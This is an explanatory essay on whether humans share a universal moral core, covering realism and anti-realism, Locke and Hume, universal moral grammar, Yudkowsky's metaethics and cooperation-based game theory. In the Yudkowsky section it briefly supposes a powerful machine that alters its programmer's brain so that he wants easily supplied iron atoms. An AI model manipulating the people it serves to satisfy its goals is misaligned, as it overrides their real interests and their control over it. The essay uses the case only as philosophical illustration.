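# Is There a Universal Core of Morality? Shared Human Psychology, Cooperation, and the Dispute between Moral Realism and Anti-Realism

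## What realism, anti-realism and a universal core of morality mean

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and that no one's opinion or attitude makes them true. Moral anti-realism is any view that denies this. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are and what, if anything, could make them correct. A universal core of morality would be a set of moral rules or judgments that all or nearly all human societies share. One argument for such a core starts from the psychology that humans share, and the other starts from problems of cooperation that arise in every society. Some philosophers think a universal core supports realism, others accept the core but reject realism, and some doubt that there is a core.

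### One judgment, several views

Few people would dispute that it is wrong to betray a friend who has helped you, but philosophers disagree about what people are accepting when they accept that judgment.

Non-cognitivists deny that the sentence is meant to state a fact. In A. J. Ayer's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, "Stealing money is wrong" is equivalent to "Stealing money!!" said in a special tone of disapproval. The judgment about the friend would then amount to "Betraying a friend who helped you!" in the same tone. One difficulty is that people can say "If betraying a friend is wrong, then paying someone else to do it is wrong too" without disapproving of anything. Non-cognitivists have to explain why moral sentences behave like sentences that can be true or false.

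Error theorists agree that the sentence is meant to state a fact, but they think nothing in the world makes it true. They view moral claims roughly as an atheist views the claim that God loves you. An error theorist may hate that the friend is hurt and the trust is gone, but still holds that the act has no property of wrongness.

Everyone else in the dispute thinks the judgment can be true, but they disagree about what makes it true. The same encyclopedia entry compares two facts about a diamond. It is made of carbon whatever anyone believes about it, but it is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that price. Realists think moral truth is like the fact about carbon, while constructivists and most relativists think it is like the fact about price.

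Constructivists hold that moral truths exist but depend on the standpoint or values of those who judge. In the Kantian form, developed by John Rawls and Christine Korsgaard, an act is permissible only if every rational agent could adopt the principle behind it. Betraying helpers whenever it is advantageous fails this test, since nobody would trust a friend if everyone lived that way. The resulting duty binds every rational being. Other constructivists begin from the values a particular person already holds, so their verdicts can differ from person to person. Rawls offered constructivism as an alternative to both realism and anti-realism, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), its place between them is still disputed. By the definition above, it is a form of anti-realism because it makes moral truths depend on the judge's standpoint.

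Relativists hold that a moral judgment is true or false only relative to some group's traditions, convictions or practices. "Betraying a helpful friend is wrong" might be true in a society that prizes personal loyalty and false in one that puts the state first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates this metaethical view from descriptive relativism, the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply about morals. A realist can accept the empirical claim and conclude that some societies are mistaken. A relativist can also be a realist, for example by believing that different duties apply to different castes because the universe is built that way. But relativists usually hold that a group's convictions make a judgment true, which is an anti-realist view.

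Realists hold that the judgment about the friend is true and that its truth is stance-independent, meaning it holds whatever anyone, individually or collectively, thinks or feels about it. Dancy (2011) observes in *Moral realism* that people cannot make actions right by agreeing that they are, any more than they can make bombs safe that way. Moral facts can still depend on states of mind such as trust, since nobody can betray a person who never trusted them. Sterelny and Fraser (2017) explain in *Evolution and Moral Realism* that a realist can let moral facts depend on what people are like and how they live together. But a realist denies that opinions about those facts constitute them.

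Some philosophers use "realism" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) counts as a realist anyone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Only some accounts also require those facts to be independent of human thought. By the looser standard many constructivists are realists, so two writers who agree about morality can still disagree about whether to call their view "realism".

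Realists also disagree among themselves. Naturalists think that moral facts are natural facts, which science can investigate, so the wrongness of betrayal might consist in the damage it does to cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* defines non-naturalism as the view that moral properties exist and are neither identical with nor reducible to natural properties. The classic argument for it comes from G. E. Moore, who pointed out in 1903 that a competent speaker can grant that something has any given natural property and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Moore inferred that goodness is not a natural property. Naturalists reply that people could once sensibly ask whether water is H2O, even though water is H2O. If that reply works, goodness could be a natural property even though the meaning of "good" leaves Moore's question open.

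### Accepted, binding and true

"Universal morality" can mean that all societies accept a rule, that the rule binds everyone, or that the rule is true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about it. Writers on the subject easily confuse these claims, but none of the three guarantees the others.

A belief can be common because of how human minds work and still be wrong. Many people expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving, although it goes straight. Suppose evolution left every human being convinced that betrayal is wrong. If the error theorists are right, that conviction would be false, and nobody would be morally bound by that rule or any other, even though every society accepted it.

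A rule can also bind all human beings without being stance-independently true. If every person, on reflection, wanted friends to rely on, and a rule against betrayal followed from this want, the rule would bind all of humanity, including people who had never thought it through. But it would bind them because of what humans value, and it would not apply to intelligent creatures who had no use for friends. A constructivist can accept this, but a realist also requires the rule to be true independently of what anyone values.

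Realists like to point out that a moral claim can be true even if nobody accepts it. If slavery is stance-independently wrong, it was wrong in any century when nobody objected to it. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), genocide could be wrong even if no one had ever committed it. A stance-independent truth also need not bind everyone. If caste duties were stance-independent, as a believer in castes might hold, the duties of one caste would still not be duties for another.

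Researchers have also confused these distinctions. They have run several experiments to measure whether ordinary people think morality is objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many of these experiments seem to have measured whether people think moral truth is the same for everyone, which is a different question.

A rule can "bind" a person in the thin sense that it covers what they do, as the rules of etiquette cover a guest who despises them. Moral rules are usually supposed to have normative authority as well, which is the power of a moral claim to give someone a reason to act whatever that person wants. Korsgaard objects that realists still need to explain this authority, because if the wrongness of deceiving people is simply a fact, it remains unclear how that fact obliges anyone to stop.

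### A shared capacity and shared content

All human beings can learn a language, but they speak thousands of different ones. Similarly, they might all share the capacity for moral judgment, meaning the ability to judge how people ought to act and to be moved by that judgment, while their judgments vary without limit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* explains that the capacity to make moral judgments and the content of those judgments can have separate origins. Natural selection may have favoured the capacity, while people may reach some of their moral conclusions by reflection, as they do in physics. Or the capacity may be a by-product of general intelligence, while evolved emotions lead people towards similar judgments. A tendency to favour relatives, for instance, may lie behind the widespread belief in special duties to family. Evidence that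 everyone makes moral judgments is therefore not evidence that everyone shares a moral core. The hypothesis of a universal moral grammar needs evidence about the content of moral judgments, because it claims that people are born with unconscious moral principles.

The word "morality" is ambiguous in a related way. A biologist who asks how morality evolved is asking about observable judgments, feelings and behaviour. A person who asks whether morality requires large sacrifices for distant strangers wants to know how to live, and a complete account of people's moral judgments would not answer that question.

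### Locke and Hume on moral diversity

The English philosopher John Locke argued in *An essay concerning human understanding*, in the late seventeenth century, that no moral principle is innate. He reasoned that everyone would know an innate rule, so no society could openly approve of breaking it. Yet for almost every rule, some society does approve. Locke tested the most promising candidate, that parents should preserve and cherish their children, and replied that Greeks and Romans had exposed unwanted infants without pity or remorse. The lurid stories he added from travel books, including one about the Mingrelians of the Caucasus burying children alive, deserve much less trust. Without relying on such reports, he also argued that a person can sensibly ask for a reason for any moral rule, even the rule to treat others as you would like them to treat you, whereas nobody asks why a thing cannot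 both be and not be.

None of this led Locke to doubt that moral rules are true. He compared them to the theorem that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles, which is certain but takes some work to see. He also exempted from this diversity the rules "absolutely necessary to hold society together". He observed that even highwaymen keep faith with one another, though only as a convenience, and that societies commonly ignore such rules in dealing with outsiders. The exception covers most of the rules that a defender of the argument from cooperation would put in the core.

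David Hume's *A Dialogue* explains moral diversity differently. A traveller named Palamedes describes a country called Fourli, whose most admired citizen, Alcheic, joined a band of conspirators and stabbed to death a close friend named Usbek, who had once saved Alcheic's life and had made him an heir. The Fourlians regard the killing as the noblest thing Alcheic ever did, so a civilized people appears to applaud the betrayal of a benefactor. Palamedes then reveals that Fourli is the ancient world under invented names and that Usbek's death is Caesar's. He concludes that custom, fashion and law are the chief foundation of moral judgment.

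The narrator disagrees. The Rhine flows north and the Rhone south because the ground slopes differently, although both rise in the same mountain and are moved by the same gravity. The admirers of Caesar's assassins valued public liberty and saw no other way to recover it from a tyrant. They would have changed their minds if someone had shown them clearly what harm assassination does. An Athenian who exposed a newborn would have said that he did it out of love, because he thought poverty worse than death. This is Locke's own best example, and Hume reads it as the same parental concern in worse circumstances. The narrator maintains that the principles are always the same, and that better reasoning and wider experience can correct the conclusions.

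Hume attached the dialogue to the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, where he traced the final moral verdict to "some internal sense or feeling" that nature has made universal in the species. The weakness of this approach is that an ingenious reader can redescribe nearly any practice as a familiar principle under unfamiliar conditions. Its defenders therefore need to say in advance which principles belong to the core and what would count against them.

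Locke believed in moral truths that not everyone accepts, while Hume believed that moral feeling has a universal source. It is less clear whether Hume left room for stance-independent truth. He derived moral distinctions from spectators' approval and disapproval, which sounds like anti-realism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports heated debate about what he meant.

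### The two arguments in numbered form

The argument from shared psychology, in the form that leads all the way to realism, has five steps:

- **P1.** All human beings, rare disorders aside, have the same evolved psychological design.
- **P2.** That design fixes part of the content of moral judgment as well as the capacity for it.
- **P3.** People who know the same facts and reason well will therefore agree on a core of moral judgments.
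- **P4.** A rule that all human beings would accept on those terms binds all human beings.
- **P5.** A rule that binds all human beings is stance-independently true.

Hume's narrator holds something close to P3. Someone who stops at P3 has a thesis about human agreement, and someone who stops at P4 has a morality for the species that a constructivist could endorse. Only P5 leads to realism, and it is false as it stands, because the rule that follows from everyone's wanting reliable friends binds all human beings without being stance-independently true. A realist who argues this way needs a better reason for the last step. People could also agree without P2, because they have all grasped the same moral truths, as they have in arithmetic. Their agreement would then result from those truths and would not be evidence of a built-in code.

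The argument from cooperation draws on two bodies of work:

- **C1.** Every human society faces the same recurrent problems of cooperation.
- **C2.** Moral rules are solutions to those problems.
- **C3.** People in every society will therefore judge the behaviour that solves them morally good.
- **C4.** Moral facts are facts about which rules and practices support stable cooperation.
- **C5.** Those facts hold whatever anyone thinks about them.
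- **C6.** A common core of moral rules is therefore stance-independently true.

The first three steps come from morality-as-cooperation, a theory that Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested against ethnographic records in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*. They list seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping kin, returning favours and respecting prior possession, and predict that people in all cultures will consider each one good. Betraying a friend who has helped you is a failure to return a favour. C1 to C3 concern what people judge good, so an error theorist could accept all three.

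C4 and C5 come from Sterelny and Fraser, who claim less than C6. They call their vindication of morality partial at most, and they expect the best set of norms to vary with a group's size, its mix of people and its way of life. C6 therefore needs the further assumption that some rules support cooperation in every kind of society. No step in the argument is about normative authority. Sterelny and Fraser accept that moral facts move people only because of what human personalities are typically like. This leaves open what reason people have to refrain from betrayal if they gain by it and do not mind it.

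## The case from shared human psychology

Defenders of the argument from shared psychology hold that genes give all human beings the same basic mental machinery, that this machinery includes moral principles, and that people who call an act "right" are applying a standard they have in common. The claim about genes comes from evolutionary psychology, the claim about principles from researchers who compare morality to language, and the claim about the word "right" from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who also wrote a popular version of the genetic argument.

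### Why complex machinery must be nearly universal

Every person is genetically unique, yet human beings seem to share one nature. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) reconcile these facts in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. They argue that sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so it would break up any complex design whose genes were not already widespread.

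*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with numbers. A complex adaptation, such as a wing, is biological machinery that needs many genes working together. Suppose it needs six, and 10% of people carry each one, independently of the others. The chance that one person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Someone who carries one of the genes has a one in 100,000 chance of carrying the other five, so the gene is almost never useful and natural selection barely favours it.

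The one person in a million who has all six genes could not start a lineage that keeps them together either. If that person has one copy of each gene, the partner has none, and the genes lie on different chromosomes, a child has a 1 in 64 chance of inheriting the full set. But if 99% of people carry each gene, about 94% have all six and therefore the complete mechanism.

Complex machinery therefore has to evolve one gene at a time. A gene that is useful by itself spreads until nearly everyone has it. Only then can another gene that depends on it spread. Yudkowsky compares this to fur, which is an advantage only where the weather is reliably cold. Once several genes depend on an older one, a change that would improve the older gene may stop the others from working, so the older gene tends to stay as it is. Some of the genes that control how a human embryo develops have recognizable counterparts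 in fruit flies.

On this view, people share the same design and differ only in details, just as one bird may have smoother feathers than another although both have wings. Yudkowsky infers that Einstein's brain had very nearly the same design as a village idiot's. The only exception he allows is the difference between men and women. Neither sex can drive the other to extinction, so two designs can persist where natural selection pushes the sexes in opposite directions.

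Yudkowsky cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals as evidence that the same holds for the mind. People in every known society tell stories, make promises, keep secrets and become sexually jealous. Yudkowsky adds that people everywhere show joy, fear and anger with the same facial expressions, though some psychologists now dispute this.

Critics of the genetic argument object that people often inherit neighbouring genes together and that selection can preserve several variants of a gene. *Evolutionary Genetics*, by Arslan and Penke, reports genetic variation behind virtually every psychological difference. Even if the genetic argument is sound, it supports only the first premise, that human beings share an evolved psychological design. It does not show that the design has any moral content.

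Z. M. Davis, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay, guessed that it was leading up to an argument for an objective human morality. Davis objected that if a moral view were really contrary to human nature, no human could hold it, so human nature cannot settle a dispute between two people. Yudkowsky replied that the essay had a different purpose, but a month later he gave psychological unity as a reason to expect moral agreement. Davis's conclusion does not yet follow, because people can hold a view that conflicts with their own deeper principles, just as they can get a sum wrong by the rules of arithmetic they accept. But a full answer to Davis must also show that people share such principles.

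The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes experiments in which Cosmides and Tooby had people look for violations of a rule. People often made mistakes when the rule was an abstract one linking numbers and colours, but they made fewer when it banned drinking under a certain age. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that moral judgment evolved as a specialized ability. But people may have more practice with drinking ages, and they can spot a rule-breaker without thinking the rule is right.

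### A grammar of moral judgment

Universal moral grammar is a more detailed proposal about what the shared psychology contains. John Rawls suggested in 1971 that describing people's sense of justice is like describing their sense of grammar. Native speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is well formed, but they usually cannot state the rule. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) gave an early statement of universal moral grammar in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, and Hauser, Young and Cushman developed the comparison with language at length in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*.

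Hauser and colleagues use the word "is" as an example. An English speaker can shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but nobody shortens "Joe is" to "Joe's" at the end of "Frank is more foolish than Joe is". Young children never make this mistake, although nobody teaches them the rule. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky say this is because children are born with a principle that the shortened form is too small to stand without a following word. The children's knowledge is unconscious, like that of a baseball player who runs to the right spot to catch a ball but could not write down the equation for its path.

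Hauser and colleagues think that moral judgment works in the same way. They argue that before people can reason about an act or respond to it emotionally, the mind has to work out who did what to whom, whether it was intentional, and what happened as a result. This is their reply to some psychologists who have held that people reach moral verdicts by conscious reasoning, and to others who have held that a quick emotional reaction produces the verdict and the reasons come afterwards.

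They offer a modest and a bold version of this idea. In the modest version, such an analysis always comes first, which almost anyone could accept. This does not support a moral core, because two people could analyse an act identically and still judge it differently. In the bold version, unconscious principles turn the analysis directly into a verdict, and any emotion comes afterwards. If so, people with damaged emotional responses should judge normally even if they behave badly. A defender of a moral core does not strictly need the bold version, since inborn emotional reactions could also lead people towards the same verdicts.

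Hauser and colleagues accept that people also form moral views through conscious reasoning. They think people reason their way to views about stem cell research, for example, because few have ready intuitions about it.

### Means, ends and side effects

Hauser and colleagues suggest that the mind builds events from actions much as a speaker builds endless sentences from a limited stock of words. Lifting an elbow means little, but lifting it and swinging it into someone's face is an assault. Nobody could memorize a verdict for every possible event, so moral principles must have blanks for an agent, an intention, an action, a person affected and a harm. A simple principle might classify an act as impermissible whenever the agent intends an action that harms someone. The verdict also depends on who fills which blank. A mother who hits her three-year-old son for no reason seems to have done something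 forbidden, but few people would say the same of a three-year-old who hits his mother.

The analysis also distinguishes an agent's ends, means and side effects. Suppose a flood threatens a village. One farmer diverts the water into a field, knowing that it will drown a man working there. Another farmer pushes a man into a sluice gate so that his body blocks the water. In both cases one man dies and the village survives. The first death is a side effect, because diverting the water would have saved the village even if the field had been empty. But the second farmer uses the man's body to stop the water, so harming him is a means of saving the village.

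Many people who would excuse the first farmer would condemn the second. Philosophers call the rule behind this pattern the principle of double effect and usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas. It can permit a harm as a side effect of pursuing a sufficiently important good, but not as a means to that good. Mikhail thinks people unconsciously apply a version of it even if they have never heard of it. Researchers have tested this mainly with stories about runaway trolleys.

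If children also apply such a distinction, it is hard to see where they learned it. Their parents do not state it, and most could not, and children see few examples that would reveal it. Defenders of moral grammar conclude that part of the principle must be innate. Linguists call this an argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Mahlmann (2023), in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, includes this argument in a theory whose principles concern justice, duties to care for others and respect for human beings. Hauser and colleagues are more cautious and leave open whether children's judgments go beyond what they have been exposed to.

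The argument is only as strong as the claim that children could not have learned the distinction. Parents teach the difference between deliberate and accidental harm whenever they accept "I didn't mean to" as an excuse, so children could have learned it from them. The difference between harm used as a means and harm foreseen as a side effect is a better test, because parents rarely mention it.

### Fixed principles and local settings

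Chomsky's followers explained the variety of languages by combining fixed principles with parameters, which are like switches with a few possible settings. A child sets them by listening to the language spoken nearby. Hauser and colleagues propose that morality works the same way, with universal principles and exceptions that each culture sets. Their main example is killing, which they say people in all cultures generally forbid, though many cultures allow exceptions and some even require it. In several Arab countries, they report, a wife's relatives are expected to kill her if her husband catches her in adultery, whereas in the historical American South it was up to the husband. They interpret this as a difference in how people are supposed to put a wrong right.

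This proposal is more definite than Hume's claim that the same principles lie behind all moral customs. Inborn principles make a language easier to learn because they rule out other possible languages, and no human language should break them. If morality works the same way, there should be moral codes that no child could learn as a first moral code. But unless theorists list the parameters in advance, they can explain away any awkward custom as easily as Hume could.

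Parameters also limit how much moral agreement the theory predicts. Native speakers of Chinese and Italian share a universal grammar, if there is one, but they cannot understand each other. Hauser and colleagues ask whether moral grammars might be mutually incomprehensible too. If culture sets the parameter for when killing is allowed, two people from different cultures could know the same facts, reason equally well and still disagree about a killing. The theory therefore supports a common core only where the principles are fixed.

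People who discover their own unconscious moral principles might start to reason with them, and could then ask whether a local exception makes sense. Linguists who discover a rule of grammar, by contrast, go on talking as before. This difference between morality and language might help the case for a universal core.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the comparison with language perhaps the most influential account that mixes innate and cultural influences on moral judgment. Liane Young, one of Hauser's co-authors, later preferred to compare the moral mind to a set of taste buds, an image she and Rottman (2014) take from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. On this view, each receptor responds innately to one type of content, and culture can adjust it only within limits. This account keeps an innate core but drops most of the grammar-like structure.

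### A fixed standard behind the word "right"

Mikhail's and Hauser's account concerns how people reach moral verdicts and leaves open whether those verdicts are true, so an error theorist could accept all of it. Yudkowsky tries to explain what would make moral verdicts true.

*The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from how people justify their actions. For example, you should press a button because it stops a train, and you should stop the train because it would otherwise kill a child tied to the track. Such a chain eventually reaches things that people value for their own sake, such as survival, happiness, fairness and control over their own lives. Yudkowsky proposes that "right" names whatever satisfies this whole collection of concerns, including the arguments that would lead a person to revise them. People use this collection every day, although nobody could write it down.

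The standard stays fixed when a person's wishes change. Suppose someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. Killing them would still be wrong, Yudkowsky argues, because the word "wrong" refers to the standard you use now. That standard includes questions like "Did anyone get killed?", not "Did I want to kill them?"

Yudkowsky thinks a moral judgment can be true without rightness being an extra ingredient of the physical world, provided that there is a definite standard behind the judgment. He imagines a mind that automatically sees any group of objects in terms of the remainder when their number is divided by five. A group of 17 would look "two-ish" to it. No instrument could detect two-ishness the way it detects electric charge, but it is still true that the remainder is two.

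The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler summary, that "I should do this" means "I would try to do this if I were fully informed". In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky rejects it by comparing two calculators. When you type in 2 + 3, one calculates 2 + 3, while the other calculates what it will itself display, so any number it displays is correct. If "right" meant "whatever I would decide", people would be like the second calculator and could never decide wrongly.

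Yudkowsky came to this problem through artificial intelligence. A powerful machine built to give its programmer whatever he wants could alter his brain to make him want iron atoms, which are easy to supply. Hardly anyone would call that a good outcome, so being right must be different from being wanted.

Ord answered that Yudkowsky still had to say where each person's standard comes from. If someone's preferences change, did the meaning of "should" change, or was the person mistaken before or after? This is a serious difficulty because Yudkowsky's standard includes arguments that can change a person's values. He writes in the essay only that all such changes grow out of a particular starting point, so it is unclear which changes count as corrections and which are like the pill.

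The account gives Yudkowsky an answer to Moore's open question about goodness. He thinks the question seems open only because nobody can see the whole standard spelled out. "Right" and a full description of the standard would refer to the same thing, just as "water" and "H2O" do.

### Moral disagreement as error

If each person had a fixed moral standard but everyone's was different, humanity would have no common morality. Yudkowsky's case for a common morality therefore depends on psychological unity. If human brains share a design, people's standards probably overlap. For example, if three people find a pie, all three will think of giving each person a third. If people do share a standard, many of their disputes may come from mistakes about what it implies.

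The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that this makes disagreement impossible. Bob says abortion is wrong, and Sally says it is not. If Bob means only that his own standard prohibits abortion, Sally can agree that it does, and they are not contradicting each other.

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky replies that Bob can be wrong about his own standard. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus can perceive, or be confused about consciousness and so draw the line around persons in the wrong place. His religious upbringing may still sway him although he no longer thinks it should. Or he may think that an act is wrong only because God forbids it, and would drop that idea if he knew more. A person's standard is like a short computer program that runs for a very long time, whose full output nobody can see in advance.

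On this account, Sally is telling Bob that most human beings, including him, would come to agree with her if they knew the same facts and had heard the same arguments. Bob is predicting the opposite. If they share a standard, at least one of them is mistaken. Yudkowsky admits that they might not share one, in which case they would only think they were disagreeing.

Their standards would have to be very similar for this to work. Yudkowsky's Bob thinks it would be enough if the two agreed "up to the third decimal place". Agreement that close may settle whether to rescue a child from a train, but abortion is controversial partly because people weigh several things they value against one another, and small differences in weight, which the genetic argument allows for, could change the verdict.

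In the comments under the essay, a reader who avoided steak because cows can probably feel pain and fear death asked whether any facts about cows' brains could bring meat-eaters to agree. Another reader replied that he accepted those facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea. Better arguments might still have changed one of their minds, but neither was obviously confused. Such disagreements are the weak point of P3, the premise that people who know the same facts and reason well will agree on a core. Yudkowsky says only that people's views might or might not be much closer after a million years of thought.

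The reply did not satisfy Chappell either. He liked it as a description of everyday disputes, but thought Bob and Sally could disagree even if no argument would ever change their minds. Some people are incurably unreasonable, and Chappell wants to be able to call them wrong. He thinks people who make moral claims are aiming at standards that all fully reasonable agents share, whereas Yudkowsky appeals to what human beings would in fact come to accept.

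### True without compelling every mind

In Yudkowsky's account, a moral claim is true if it matches the standard, but it persuades only those who have that standard or something close to it. Dividing 17 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2 even for a creature that does not care about remainders. Similarly, killing is wrong even if a machine that wanted only to make paperclips would not care. Yudkowsky thinks there are too many possible kinds of mind for any argument to convince them all.

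He therefore gives up the normative authority that people usually think moral rules have, and does not think this is a loss. If a great light in the sky announced that pain is better than happiness, people would still have to decide whether to obey it.

Readers disagreed about what to call this view. One pointed out that an act may objectively meet a given standard, but nothing outside the standards shows that one is more correct than another. A second agreed and said that people commonly call this position relativism or, more technically, moral anti-realism. A third countered that Yudkowsky thinks all humans share the same standard. This distinguishes his view from the view that each culture has its own moral truths, but a standard shared by one species is still only one of many possible standards.

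Yudkowsky is a realist by the looser definition. The stricter definition also requires moral truths to be stance-independent, which the pill example may not establish. It shows that killing would not become right if people came to approve of it. But if human beings had evolved differently, they might have used the word "right" for a different standard, and their statements using the word would have been true. Yudkowsky can answer that this changes only the meaning of a word, just as horses would still have four legs if people called a horse's tail a leg.

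On that answer, "killing is wrong" stays true even if what people think or feel changes. But the answer shows only that those differently evolved people would be mistaken by the standard that actual human beings happen to have. Someone who thinks realism requires only that moral truths stay true through such changes can call Yudkowsky a realist. Many realists also want the other standard to be mistaken in its own right, and psychological unity is no argument for that.

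## The case from cooperation

People might share moral rules even if evolution had built none into their brains, because people everywhere have to raise children, settle quarrels and decide whom to trust, and some ways of doing so work better than others. Morality-as-cooperation holds that moral rules are solutions to such problems of living together. Curry and colleagues think that natural selection produced some of the solutions and that people invented others. To identify these problems, they use game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which what one person gets depends partly on what others do.

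### Why people can fail to cooperate

In a zero-sum game, such as poker, one player can win only what another loses. Much of social life is a non-zero-sum game, in which the parties can all gain or all lose, depending on what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example. Bill owns a blue cap but prefers red ones, and Rose owns a red cap but prefers blue ones. Each must choose whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. Each values the cap they start with at 1, the other's cap at 2, and both caps together at 3.

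| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | Bill 2, Rose 2 | Bill 0, Rose 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | Bill 3, Rose 0 | Bill 1, Rose 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If Rose keeps, he gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. He does better by keeping his cap whatever she does, and the same is true of her. So they both keep their caps and get 1 each, although an exchange would have given them 2 each.

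Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Staying silent or giving the cap is "cooperating", and confessing or keeping the cap is "defecting". The players don't have to be selfish, since Bill and Rose might want the caps for their children. They don't have to reason, either. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) explains that in evolutionary game theory, strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population and the others dwindle. If people met at random and only once, defectors would take over.

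### When conditional cooperation pays

Bill and Rose have more reason to cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose after each round there is a probability δ of another, with new caps to trade. Rose gives her cap as long as Bill gives his, but if he ever keeps his, she keeps hers from then on.

The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). If Bill always gives, he can expect a total of 2/(1 − δ). If he keeps his cap from the start, he gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which comes to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Giving is at least as good when

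2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

With a three in four chance of another round, Bill can expect 8 from giving and 6 from keeping. With a one in four chance, he can expect about 2.7 from giving and 3.3 from keeping. In general, giving does at least as well as keeping when the chance of another round, δ, is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R is the payoff when both cooperate, and P is the payoff when both defect.

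It matters that nobody knows which round will be the last, because in theory players who do know should defect throughout. Nothing follows the last round, so neither player has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the round before then earns no reward either, and so on back to the first. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the players did not defect throughout. The mathematician John Nash suggested that people cannot reason backwards through so many moves. He also noted that a strategy like Rose's is stable when play has no fixed end.

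Rose's strategy is harsh, because one lapse ends cooperation for good. A player of tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, so a partner who has defected can make amends. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat needs the same one in two chance of another round to sustain cooperation.

Repeated play can also sustain much worse arrangements. If everyone else defects, a person who starts giving only loses. Or suppose Rose gives every time and Bill gives in two rounds out of three. He averages about 2.3 a round and she averages about 1.3, which is still more than the 1 she would get without exchange. If they are likely to keep meeting and she has nobody else to trade with, the arrangement can last. Repeated play can therefore explain why people cooperate without explaining why they would do so on fair terms.

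### Seven problems and their solutions

Earlier accounts of morality as cooperation concentrated on helping relatives and returning favours. Curry thinks that biology and game theory distinguish at least seven problems, each with its own solution and its own kind of moral rule. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, pair them with virtues and vices, roughly as follows:

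| Problem | Solution | Virtues | Vices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | Favouring kin | Care for family | Neglect, incest |
| Coordinating with others | Acting as a group | Loyalty, solidarity | Betrayal, treason |
| Exchanging favours | Conditional cooperation | Trustworthiness, forgiveness | Cheating, ingratitude |
| Winning a contest without a fight | Displaying strength | Bravery, generosity | Cowardice, miserliness |
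| Losing a contest without a fight | Giving way | Respect, humility | Disrespect, arrogance |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Sharing it out | Fairness, impartiality | Favouritism |
| Deciding who keeps a resource | Deferring to the holder | Respect for property | Theft, trespass |

Biologists use kin selection to explain why people help their relatives. A gene that encourages such help can spread because relatives often carry copies of it. Full siblings have a one in two chance of inheriting the same copy from a parent, so the gene spreads if the help lets the sibling have more than twice as many extra children as the helper gives up.

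Coordination is a different problem from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two hunters can each catch a hare alone or catch a stag together. Both prefer the stag, and neither gains by cheating. But a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so each needs to be confident that the other will turn up. Leaders, traditions and badges of membership can provide that confidence. Loyalty and respect for local custom could therefore be virtues everywhere, even though the customs differ.

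Curry and colleagues model exchange as a prisoner's dilemma, and they expect people to approve of whatever keeps conditional cooperation going, which includes gratitude and apology but also revenge.

The other four solutions settle conflicts. Suppose two people want some food worth 4, and the loser of a fight would suffer an injury worth −10. If they are evenly matched, each can expect (4 − 10)/2 = −3 from fighting. Both would do better to split the food and get 2 each, and bargaining theory predicts equal shares between people with equal power. Both would also do better if whoever got there first kept the food, since one would get 4 and the other 0. A rule that the newcomer takes the food would give the same payoffs, so something else must explain why people would favour the holder.

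If one of two contestants is stronger and has a four in five chance of winning, a fight is worth 1.2 to the stronger and −7.2 to the weaker. Both do better if the stronger displays that strength and the weaker gives way. Curry and colleagues use such contests to explain why people admire both the "heroic" virtues, such as courage, and the "monkish" ones, such as humility, although the two sets seem contradictory.

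These rules can conflict. Bank robbers may be loyal to one another, and an employee may have to disobey a boss to report a crime. Curry and colleagues predict that people will condemn cooperation only when it undermines larger cooperation, and approve of uncooperative behaviour only when it makes larger cooperation possible. The prediction is useful only if we can tell independently which cooperation is larger. Otherwise, a defender of the theory could explain away any exception, much as Hume's narrator could with foreign customs.

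### Why people judge one another

Explaining why mothers care for their children does not explain why strangers condemn a mother who doesn't. Curry and colleagues suggest that people judge others to decide whom to cooperate with, to warn friends about cheats, or to recruit allies against an offender. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) adds judgment to the games. After each encounter, an observer uses a rule to give each player one of two reputations, and players consider those reputations when they next choose what to do. In a model like this, a rule for judging people can help keep cooperation stable.

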